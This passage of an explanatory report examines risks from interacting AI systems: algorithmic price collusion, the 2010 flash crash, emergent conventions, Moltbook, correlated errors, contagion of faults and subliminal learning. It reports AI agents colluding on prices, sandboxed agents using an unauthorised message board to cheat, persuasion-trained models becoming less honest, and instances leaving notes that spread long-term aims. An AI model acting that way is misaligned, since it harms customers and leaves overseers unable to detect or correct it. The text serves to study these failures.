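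Longer experiments with current models would be more informative if they can separate learning from habit. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) recommends running the same agents without memory, with a full transcript, and with deliberately outdated memories. Many studies of language-model agents omit such comparisons, so it is hard to tell whether an agent changed because its opponent did.

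### Stable, predictable and good

Lorè and colleagues distinguish between whether a group settles down, whether it is predictable, and whether the result is acceptable. People often assume that the first implies the other two, and the examples so far show why they should be kept separate. In the table, a group counts as stable if it returns to one fixed state after a small disturbance.

| Group | Stable? | Predictable? | Good outcome? |
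|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and detection programs that take turns | No | Yes, they repeat a circuit | As good on average as at equilibrium |
| Chaotic learners in rock-paper-scissors | No | Only briefly | As good on average as at equilibrium |
| Qwen pairs alternating in Harmony | No | Yes, they switch every round | No, at most half the available score |
| Learners with shared interests and long memories | Yes | Not in advance, because it depends on where they start | Depends which state they reach |
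| Two players who always betray each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | Yes | No, 1 point each instead of 3 |

A group that cycles may be easy to oversee. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) points out that recurrent behaviour roughly repeats itself, so it becomes more predictable the longer someone watches. An overseer who had seen a few cycles of the fraud game could predict when the checks would next be weakest. Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, propose predicting the whole set of states among which the learners will keep moving, rather than a single equilibrium. An evaluator could then test whether every state in that set is acceptable, which is more realistic than waiting for the group to stop.

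Stability also makes bad outcomes hard to change. Two players who always betray each other are at equilibrium, so neither gains by cooperating alone. If one briefly tries it, the pair goes back to betrayal. Pricing programs that have settled on high prices can be just as stable. A monitor that raises an alarm only when behaviour changes would miss both problems.

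## Group behaviour that no single system shows

When two pricing programs settle on high prices, an evaluator who tests either one alone may find nothing wrong. Each follows its instructions, which don't include colluding, and reacts sensibly to its rival. Customers overpay only because the two programs share a market.

### A test for emergence

Group behaviour is emergent if testing each member alone would not have revealed it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergence more strictly, as behaviour of the whole that nobody can deduce or explain from its individual components. That definition is hard to apply because investigators can often explain a group's behaviour after it happens. An overseer needs to know what a test would have found beforehand.

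Testing a single AI system can reveal some harms, but not those that arise from how systems respond to one another. A purchasing agent that misplaces a decimal point and orders 1,000 pallets instead of 10 can ruin its owner, but a thorough test of that agent could have found the error. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If a thousand assistants did this, the restaurants would be fully booked and half empty, but a tester who saw one assistant do it could have estimated the total harm by multiplying by a thousand. If the restaurants' agents then learned to accept more bookings than they have tables, the assistants might respond by booking earlier and in more places. A test of one assistant wouldn't show this race, because it depends on both sides.

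Whether a pattern counts as emergent also depends on how good the tests are, so a pattern can stop being emergent as tests improve. For example, an evaluator can test a pricing agent against a scripted rival that suddenly cuts its price, to see how the agent retaliates. A more realistic script lets the evaluator foresee more of the group's behaviour, but with a realistic enough script the evaluator is in effect running the whole group.

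Groups of AI agents that no longer learn can also behave in ways that no single agent does. Evidence of group effects is therefore a reason to worry about learning systems in particular only if learning causes those effects, speeds them up or makes them harder to foresee.

### Failure to coordinate, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by what the agents want and by whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure among agents that share a goal. Conflict occurs when agents' goals partly differ and another outcome would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. This broad definition covers overfishing a lake as well as war. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as in a market.

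To demonstrate miscoordination, researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. Unspecialised models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated encounters (5%), while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). Each specialised model was following the rules it had learned, so both would have passed a test against those rules. Because the specialised and unspecialised models were copies of the same model, the comparison also isolates the effect of learning. The researchers chose two rules that they knew would clash, and anyone could have predicted the result by comparing the rulebooks. That comparison would not be possible for copies that learn separately at work, because they would have no rulebooks.

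One example of conflict comes from GovSim, a test in which groups of language-model agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent gains by taking more, but if the group takes too much, the resource collapses. Among 15 models, even the most advanced prevented collapse in only 54% of cases. The models' weights were frozen, but agents in such repeated dilemmas can still respond to one another, and when one starts to take too much, the others often take more as well.

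Better models should reduce miscoordination, because agents that communicate well can agree on a plan. But Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because the agents' own goals go against the outcome people want. Collusion can also happen outside markets. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board in July 2026 to help one another cheat.

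### Prices that nobody agreed on

Pricing is the best-studied case. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers that set prices by Q-learning, a simple form of learning from trial and error. Each program keeps a table with an estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-run value of charging price a after seeing last round's prices s. After every round it revises the entry it used:

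Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the program has just made, s′ is the new set of prices, α is the speed of learning, and δ is how much a unit of profit next round is worth compared with one now. The programs knew nothing about the market at the start and could not send messages.

Two pricing programs typically gained about 85% of the extra profit a monopolist would earn over competitive pricing. Three programs gained 64% and four gained 56%. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut prices in response, and over the next few rounds both returned to high prices. The programs had therefore learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels hold together, and had not merely failed to discover that lower prices sell more.

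A short calculation shows why this can pay. Suppose n sellers of identical goods share a monopoly profit M equally. Keeping to the high price for ever is worth M/n + δM/n + δ²M/n + …, which adds up to M/[n(1 − δ)]. A seller that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole of M once, and if everyone then competes hard, it earns nothing afterwards. Keeping to the high price is at least as good when

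δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

High prices are harder to sustain with more sellers. Two sellers need δ to be at least 0.5, three need 0.67, and ten need 0.9. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that experiments with human players found the same pattern. In the model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a less patient agent has a stronger reason to undercut, so a market of agents with different time horizons should be more competitive than one of identical agents.

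In the Q-learning experiments, a particular kind of learning produced the whole pattern. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reviews research which found that whether prices end up competitive can depend on whether a program also learns from counterfactual payoffs, the profits that other prices would have earned. Prices can also rise without learning. The same review cites a finding that prices rise for all sellers when some adopt faster pricing technology. If a rival knows that a program will match any price cut within minutes, it has little reason to cut, even if the program follows a fixed rule.

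An obvious objection to the simulations is that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, which is more trial and error than any shop could sustain. Evidence from German petrol stations partly answers this objection. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024) examines what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Where two stations competed only with each other, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not after only one had. An earlier 2020 version of the study estimated the rise at 28%.

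This is close to a real-life application of the test for emergence, because a regulator who studied a single adopter would have found no effect on margins. The earlier version also reported that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, as one would expect if the programs were slowly learning to avoid competition. But the economists couldn't see inside the software and had to infer which stations used it from sudden changes in pricing. Station owners could also have been learning during that year.

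Language models remove the need for a long training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave each of two agents a firm to run and told it in ordinary words to maximise long-term profit. After each round, each agent received both prices and its own sales. Its instructions did not include the demand formula, identify its rival as a computer program, or suggest retaliation or restraint. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

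The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Agents repeatedly told to focus on long-term profit earned almost as much as a monopolist would. Agents told that a lower price could increase the quantity sold set lower prices, though still above the competitive level. Critics often object that language models are sensitive to prompts, so an experiment's result may reflect the researchers' phrasing. Here that sensitivity is also a practical problem, because an owner could choose either wording innocently, and a regulator who read the instructions would find nothing about collusion.

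Fish and colleagues also investigated why the agents kept prices high. The agents with the more profitable instructions wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, the researchers rewound a session to a chosen round, replaced the agent's latest reasoning with a passage from another session about avoiding price wars, and let the session continue. Prices were substantially higher than without the replacement. A 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, for firms that use different kinds of pricing agent, and for agents told to discount the future. This suggests that collusion between language models is more robust than the theory of unequal patience implies, at least between two sellers.

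The weights stayed frozen, so the agents adjusted only through the record of past rounds. Much of the behaviour came from what the models had learned in training. A tester who read one agent's reasoning, or set it against a scripted rival, could have discovered its aversion to price wars. The same is true of the case in *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026), where both sellers use one pre-trained model with an internal bias. If a single copy of a model leans towards high prices, high prices from two copies are closer to the sum of their individual behaviour than to an emergent group effect.

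Human managers behave in much the same way. Fish and colleagues cite research in which managers with strong cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills undercut their rivals, fought more price wars and earned less. A capable pricing agent may simply set prices as a capable manager would, but more sellers can have one. Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, and so has Xianyu, China's largest second-hand marketplace.

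### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is a joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the market. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price.

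High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and soon tried to resell them. There were few other buyers, so the programs traded with one another. In 14 seconds they exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The selling program treated this volume as a sign of a busy market and sold faster.

The loop can be written in a simplified form. Let s be the number of contracts the program sells in a minute, B the volume from unrelated trading, and m the number of times traders exchange each of those contracts within the minute, including the first sale. Then

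sₜ₊₁ = 0.09(B + msₜ)

If 0.09m is less than 1, sales settle at a steady rate. If it is greater than 1, which happens when each contract changes hands more than about 11 times, the program's sales raise volume enough to make it sell even more. Testing the program on recorded data would not have revealed this, because recorded volume doesn't respond to the program's sales.

No trading firm could have stopped the crash alone, which makes it an early example of what Reid and colleagues describe as failures that lie outside any single organisation's controls. The exchange was able to intervene because all the futures orders passed through it. An automatic rule halted futures trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover.

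Learning is not needed to explain any of this. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that the high-speed traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Their programs traded as they did every day, which made things worse in those conditions. Learning could have helped, for example if the selling program had learned to discount volume that came from traders passing contracts among themselves. It could also have made the danger harder to find, because programs that an exchange had tested together in April might have behaved differently by May.

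The official account of the crash has been challenged. In 2015 American authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same futures market by placing large orders he meant to cancel, and said this had contributed to the crash. People had caused market panics for centuries before computers traded, and they contributed to this one. But a human panic lasts long enough for people to notice it and telephone one another, which nobody can do in 14 seconds.

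### Conventions and group bias

Groups of language models can also develop shared habits that nobody gave them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), had between 24 and 200 agents play a naming game. In each round, the researchers paired agents at random, and each agent picked a name from a list. Pairs earned points if their names matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent had a record of only its own last few rounds and no information that it was part of a larger group. Even so, whole groups came to use the same name.

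In some versions of the game, an agent with no history showed no preference between the available names, yet groups of such agents settled on one name far more often than on the other. The bias came from how the agents reacted to experience. An invented example shows how little it takes. Suppose agents start with names A and B equally often. Whenever a pair disagrees, the agent that chose B switches to A with a probability of 55%, and the one that chose A switches to B with a probability of 45%. If x is the share using A, a random pair disagrees with probability 2x(1 − x), and the share changes in each round by

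Δx = (0.55 − 0.45) × x(1 − x)

x starts at 50% and reaches about 96% after 30 rounds. An evaluator who asked each new agent to choose would see an even split. Testing how agents respond after a disagreement could reveal the ten-point difference, but the evaluator would need a large sample and a reason to look for it.

The researchers also added small groups of agents that always used a different name. Enough of these agents could overturn an established convention, though the number required varied widely between models.

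Learning is essential here, because agents with no memory could not form a convention, but the agents learned only in context. The names were meaningless, each group consisted of copies of one model, and human groups also form conventions in similar games. The experiment shows how a bias can get past individual tests, but not that agents with real jobs would develop a harmful bias, such as a shared habit of refusing a certain kind of customer.

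### Moltbook and its human operators

In January 2026, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offered a chance to observe a large group outside the laboratory. On the site, which works like Reddit, agents built on the open-source OpenClaw software post, comment, vote and join topic-based communities. Within days, posts announced a religion based on crustaceans, declared humanity obsolete and appeared to invent a private language. Newspapers around the world reported them as signs of machine consciousness.

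In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) investigated how much of this came from people. OpenClaw agents wake up on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent should post at regular intervals unless its owner keeps prompting it. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each agent's posts by the average gap, and classed a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and one above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents that posted at least five times over 14 days, 15.3% looked autonomous by this measure, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. Li also examined six phenomena that had spread widely and could not trace any of them to a clearly autonomous agent.

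The timing measure is rough. Li checked it against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and found that 87.7% of the first agents to return had irregular timing. But interruptions also make regular agents look irregular. An agent with nine gaps of four hours and one of 48 would score about 1.6, well inside the human-influenced range, so the shares depend on how the calculation treats the shutdown. Promotional language and similar signs in the posts also didn't match the timing. Other evidence of human control doesn't depend on timing. Four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments, and security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents.

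Humans influence even an agent that keeps to its schedule. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that determine what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up. The paper compares a Moltbook agent to a programmable persona.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed Moltbook until October and collected more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Activity peaked at 124,000 agents a week soon after the launch, then fell by more than 90%. As on human networks, a few posts received most of the attention, and interest in a post faded at roughly the same rate as on Twitter. Other patterns differed. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. Moltbook discussions also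 grew wider without growing deeper, and the longest chain in a discussion was typically three replies.

The distribution of attention counts as emergent, since no single agent has one. But it is weak evidence of anything like a society. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) notes that such patterns can arise from general properties of networks, whoever the members are. *Form Without Function* (2026) finds that agents hardly ever argued or returned one another's attention, and that most changes in their behaviour followed changes in their instructions. Agents changed their behaviour overnight when the platform imposed hard limits, but largely ignored softer guidance. Their flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same, which suggests that these came from the underlying models.

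Moltbook therefore provides little evidence about groups of learning agents. Its agents built up some context from earlier exchanges, but *Form Without Function* describes them as lacking persistent memory and real goals, and they had nothing to gain from what they learned. Moltbook is more useful as a warning about evidence, because well-informed people mistook a mixture of human prompting, marketing and automatic replies for spontaneous machine behaviour for a few days, until investigators examined how the posts were produced.

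### Selection against restraint

Bariach and Law use a story about fishing to illustrate another way a group can go wrong. A hundred boats set out, and a radio warning reports whales ahead. Ninety boats turn back and catch nothing, while ten carry on and return with a full catch. The ninety learn from this to ignore the next warning, without anyone having to persuade them.

Selection and learning could each reduce the number of careful boats. Under selection, boats that earn more become more numerous. If the ten careless boats and their successors grow in number by 10% a season relative to the careful ones, the ratio of careless to careful boats rises from 1/9 to 1.1ⁿ/9 after n seasons, and the careless boats become the majority in the 24th season. Under learning, captains change how they behave. If a fifth of the captains who still turn back stop doing so each season, the careful share after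 n seasons is 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ, which falls below half in the third season.

A group of frozen agents can change only through selection, as owners replace the ones that earn less. Agents that learn can also change without anyone replacing them, so an overseer who had approved all hundred systems would find that the register still listed the same hundred but many of them now behaved differently.

For AI systems to follow the story, they would have to differ in restraint, an agent's successors would have to inherit its conduct, and restraint would have to put an agent at a disadvantage. The first two conditions are easy to meet, because developers make different choices and copying weights or notes takes little effort. El and Zou's experiment suggests that the third sometimes holds, since models trained to win over buyers and voters usually became less honest. In other kinds of work, restraint is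 an advantage. A hospital will prefer an agent that never leaks records, and an agent that cheats its trading partners may soon lose them.

Finally, the people who choose between agents would have to overlook the harm or not mind it. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich dispute a related claim by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent beings. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) presents their alternative, domestication. Developers and customers can choose obedient AI systems, just as people breed animals for qualities such as docility.

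Domestication describes a market well when buyers can see what an agent does and suffer if it misbehaves. It is less reassuring when someone else suffers. Breeders have produced flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe because buyers like how they look, and the whales harmed in the fishing story have no say in which agents people buy. Breeders also work slowly, over generations of animals that they can inspect. An agent that learns from its results every day may pick up a profitable bad habit long before its owner compares it with others on the market. Penalties could reverse the incentive if someone detects enough of the misconduct.

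### Processes that continue whoever takes part

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch made a broader argument about processes that lead to much the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. He called these processes robust and agent-agnostic. If one participant refuses, another takes its place. A race between firms to automate may be an example, because a firm that stays out loses its customers to firms that don't. The flash crash was not, because it might not have happened without that day's large sale.

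Critch's main example is a fictional "production web". Companies adopt AI tools that help managers, then let the tools do the managing. The companies that automate most completely grow fastest. They begin to trade mainly with one another, because other automated companies respond more quickly than people do. Boards and regulators can no longer follow the transactions, but profits and share prices are excellent, so nobody has a strong reason to stop. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as clean water and farmland. No single system decides to harm humanity, and if a more responsible company replaced any one of these companies, competitors would take over its business.

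Much the same thing could happen without learning after release if companies upgraded to better frozen models every few months. Learning would shorten the intervals between improvements. It would also let each company's system adapt to the automated systems it trades with, so that its habits came to suit those systems better than they suited people.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that nobody intervenes. If each company had an AI system that served its owners' interests, the system should warn them that their water supply was at risk, and the owners could support a law that bound every company. Critch would reply that understanding a collective problem has often not been enough to solve it, as overfishing by human crews shows. But harmful processes of this kind are older than AI, and governments have brought some of them under control. No experiment has tested the production web,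 and most of its early steps have not happened yet, since the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely linked even their own agents.

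## Failures that strike many systems at once

Suppose fifty hospitals discover on the same morning that their scheduling agents have stopped booking follow-up appointments. The agents may all run on one model, and a new format for patient records may have exposed the same flaw in every copy. That would be a common-cause failure, which would have happened even if the agents had never communicated. Alternatively, one hospital's agent may have learned a bad rule and saved it to a library of procedures that the other forty-nine consult. That would be contagion, in which a fault, value or instruction passes from one system to another through a link between them.

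Contagion and shared flaws need different remedies. Disconnecting the hospitals from one another stops contagion but does nothing about a shared flaw. Buying a different model for half of them limits the damage from a shared flaw, but a bad rule written in plain English can still spread, because a different model can read and follow it. Relying on a few frozen models leaves systems fully exposed to shared flaws, whereas learning gives contagion more ways to spread and makes its effects last.

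### Why a few frozen models can be more dangerous

If 1,000 companies each use an AI system with a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, and the failures are independent, about ten companies will have one each year, usually between 4 and 16. If all 1,000 use one model that has the same 1% chance but fails either everywhere or nowhere, the long-run average is still ten failures a year. But on average, no company has a failure in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 have one in the remaining year.

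The second arrangement is worse if the total harm grows faster than the number of failures. Ten companies whose payroll systems fail can hire consultants or use a rival's supplier, but if every company's payroll system fails, everyone who might have helped has the same problem.

Freezing the model adds to the danger because a flaw stays in place until the developer releases a fix. An attacker can buy access, take their time finding an input that makes the model misbehave, and expect it to work on every other customer's copy. If there were instead a thousand forks that had each learned different things, the attacker would have to test more and would be less sure that an input that worked on one fork would work on the others.

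Companies with different models can still share a supplier. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that critical functions may come to depend on a few cloud and model providers, a problem that traditional outsourcing rules already handle poorly in finance. In markets, a shared tendency among agents can also reinforce itself. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studies language-model agents that trade in simulated markets. When the agents lean the same way, part of their combined action doesn't cancel out, no matter how many agents there are. Their trades then move the prices they all respond to, so an error can compound.

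As with pooled learning, the overseer at least has only one model to test and repair, so the argument against relying on a few frozen models is about the flaws that testing misses.

### Algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region that grows only one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that monoculture can do harm even when nothing disrupts the shared algorithm. In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order, from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate program that gives both firms the same ranking. Under fairly mild conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm's best choice is to use the program,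 even though both would do better if neither used it.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 0 to a firm. Every ranking of them is either correct or exactly reversed. A firm's own ranking is correct 80% of the time, and the program's is correct 87% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival ranks for itself | Rival uses the program |
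|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks for itself | 5.48 | 5.24 |
| Firm uses the program | 5.94 | 5.35 |

A firm gains by using the program whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each gets 5.35 instead of 5.48. Two separate rankings miss the best candidate only if both are wrong, which happens 4% of the time, while the shared ranking misses her 13% of the time.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how much systems tend to fail the same people. The measure is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. For example, if three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly reject 0.1% of applicants. If the true figure is 2%, the measure is 20.

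In one set of experiments, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, which surprised the researchers. These effects depended on how each system had adapted the model. Training only a simple final layer on top of the frozen model made failures more alike than fine-tuning did, so copies that change more in training may also differ more in how they fail.

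Raghavan has since argued that critics overstate the problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if there are 90 jobs for 100 people, ten people go without whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. They add that monoculture might even make discrimination easier to find and remove, because the outcomes follow from one ranking. They accept that using different algorithms brings in more information and gives unfamiliar candidates a better chance, but argue that a single algorithm combining all of them could do at least as well, if anyone could build it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss of welfare in a related hiring model and finds no grave risk.

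Much of this defence depends on scarcity. When a shared algorithm wrongly rejects one candidate, another gets the job. But when a shared flaw makes a thousand agents delete their owners' files, nobody gets a corresponding benefit.

### What averaging cannot remove

How much safety variety provides depends on how closely the systems' errors go together. Suppose n systems estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. (Variance measures how widely errors scatter. Correlation is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that rise and fall in exact step.) The variance of the average is the sum of n terms σ² and n(n − 1) terms ρσ², divided by n², which simplifies to

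σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 100 systems are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance falls to 0.01σ². With ρ = 0.5 it falls only to 0.505σ², and even a million systems would not bring it below 0.5σ². In general, n systems do as well as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so 100 systems with ρ = 0.5 do only as well as just under 2 independent systems.

Researchers have measured ρ on several kinds of task. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates by small models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives the usual range for human forecasters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) examines 62 tasks. The last column of the table follows from the formula.

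| Systems | ρ | Equivalent independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| 15 small models, estimates | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| 3 companies' models, forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| 3 human forecasters | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.9 to 2.5 |
| Claude and Gemini, 62 tasks | 0.12 | 1.8 |

The last row is an exception. On the same 62 tasks, the errors of most other models had a correlation of about 0.90, but the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two most accurate models, differed from those of the other models and from each other. Claude and Gemini can therefore be close to independent on one set of tasks and nearly interchangeable on another, so an overseer can't assume that ρ measured on one set will hold on others.

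### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this question. It used the answers that more than 350 models had given to thousands of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong answers per question, picking wrong answers at random would produce agreement a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60% of the time. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between the two.

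When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company, or if both were accurate models, even from different companies. The best models may be converging, or some wrong answers may be more plausible than others and good models may choose only those. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

They also simulated hiring with real CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a language model picked at random. If 20 firms had ranked applicants by lottery, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would have had no interview. With language models, about 20% had none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job, but varying the models clearly did much less to prevent applicants from being rejected everywhere than 20 independent opinions would have.

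Correlations between pairs can also hide the worst case, in which every system fails together. Suppose three models answer four questions. All three get the first question wrong, and each model also gets a different one of the remaining questions wrong. Every model is wrong half the time, and each pair is wrong together on one question in four, as independence predicts, so the correlation ρ is 0 for every pair. Now suppose instead that all three get the first question right, and a different pair gets each of the remaining questions wrong. The error rates and correlations are the same, but the models never all fail together.

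In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proved this point in general and then tested 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about two and a half times as many as the correlations predicted. That is only 17 problems, so the figure is uncertain. But neither a vote among the models nor a program that picked the best model for each problem could have answered any of them correctly. Anyone who plans to have one model check another should measure how often both fail at once.

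### Whether models have the same ideas

Models may also give similar answers when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor about time, and used software to score how close the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 71% to 82%. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our".

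*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) gives a baseline for those percentages. It found that two answers to the same request typically score about 70% even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a format. Some excess similarity remained after allowing for this, since the original study's answers passed 80% two to three times as often as answers with different ideas did. The models did favour certain ideas (four-fifths of the answers about time, for example, compared it to a river), but asking them differently produced more variety. Neither study collected answers from people, so neither can show that people's answers would have been more varied. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compared models with people in coordination games and found that the models' choices were much more alike, even when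 nothing rewarded agreement.

### Channels for contagion

Similar systems can fail together without any contact. For a failure to spread from one system to another, they need some channel between them, and messages are enough. One agent can pass a false claim to another in a message even if neither is learning. If the receiving agent can learn, it can retain the claim after the conversation ends.

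*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* uses the term "memetic spread" for the passing of goals and values between AI instances. Until recently this needed human help. Some chatbot personas persuaded users to start the same persona in other chats, or to post descriptions of it online for other people to copy. Shared memory, the most direct channel already in use, removes the need for a human go-between, for example when several coding agents read the same file of project notes.

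The post draws on researcher Alex Mallen's argument that dangerous values are especially likely to spread this way. An instance that wants long-term influence has a reason to leave notes that will give later instances the same aim, whereas an instance that only wants to finish its current task does not. Mallen adds that most aims of this kind are dangerous. The argument is plausible, but the documented cases involve models playing a persona that wanted to survive, which is weaker evidence than an agent leaving such notes unprompted during ordinary work. Readable memory helps oversight in several ways, but it also makes this kind of spread easier, because an agent that wants to copy what it has become needs to copy only a few files. The post nevertheless treats shared memories that nobody can read as the greater danger.

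*Contagion Networks* (2026) measured a milder version of this kind of failure. The researchers gave one agent a preference for a certain strategy and tracked how that preference spread to other agents through a shared memory of evaluations. It grew stronger in some conditions and faded in others. The models' built-in leanings influenced the outcome more than their instructions did.

Shared updates can spread failures faster. If a developer pools what its systems learn, a bad lesson can reach every customer in the next update. What began as contagion then becomes a common-cause failure, because every customer runs the same faulty weights. Systems can also train on one another's output. A company may do this deliberately, to copy a stronger model, or unknowingly, by collecting text from the web.

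### A reproduction number for faults

Epidemiologists judge whether a disease will spread by its reproduction number R, the average number of people whom one case infects. The same sum works for a fault. Suppose a faulty agent deals with 10 other agents a day, each contact passes on the fault with a probability of 0.05, and three days go by before someone repairs the agent. Then

R = 10 × 0.05 × 3 = 1.5

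Each generation of faulty agents is on average 1.5 times as large as the one before, so the tenth generation after the first case averages about 58 agents. If someone catches the fault within one day, R falls to 0.5, and an outbreak averages only 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 agents, including the first. R stays below 1 only if repair takes less than two days. Even with R = 1.5, about 40% of faults die out on their own, so several small outbreaks do not rule out a large one.

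Some experiments fit this picture. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted one error in the instructions of the first agent in a team and counted how many agents adopted it. Its model has a similar threshold at 1, above which a single error can spread quickly through the group. In teams arranged as a chain, the error advanced one agent at a time.

Beliefs can spread less easily than this, and can also be harder to remove. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told small language models that some of their ten peers had accepted a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Boston, and measured how likely each model was to accept it too. The probability stayed low until enough peers agreed, then rose steeply. For a plausible forecast, models needed three peers to agree if those peers were experts, and more than nine if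 they were unreliable. Models whose instructions made them credulous needed only one, and sceptical models never accepted the forecast.

With a threshold like this, R is misleading in both directions. A single carrier may infect nobody, so the fault looks harmless, but several carriers around one agent can convert that agent. In groups of 30 agents, the belief spread to 67% of agents on average when each agent's contacts were also linked to one another, and to 43% when the links were random. Once every agent believed the claim, the belief persisted after the researchers removed all the pressure that had established it, most strongly for the least plausible claims. The agents gave one-word answers and had no way to check the forecast. An agent that can look up the facts should be harder to convert and easier to correct.

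### Subliminal learning

A trait can pass from one model to another through training data that appears unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In the basic experiment, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers, which never mention cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may now say cats.

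The mathematics is simplest when teacher and student start from the same weights. Let Δ be the small change to those weights that gave the teacher its obsession. On any input x, the two models' outputs then differ by roughly J(x)Δ, where the matrix J(x) describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

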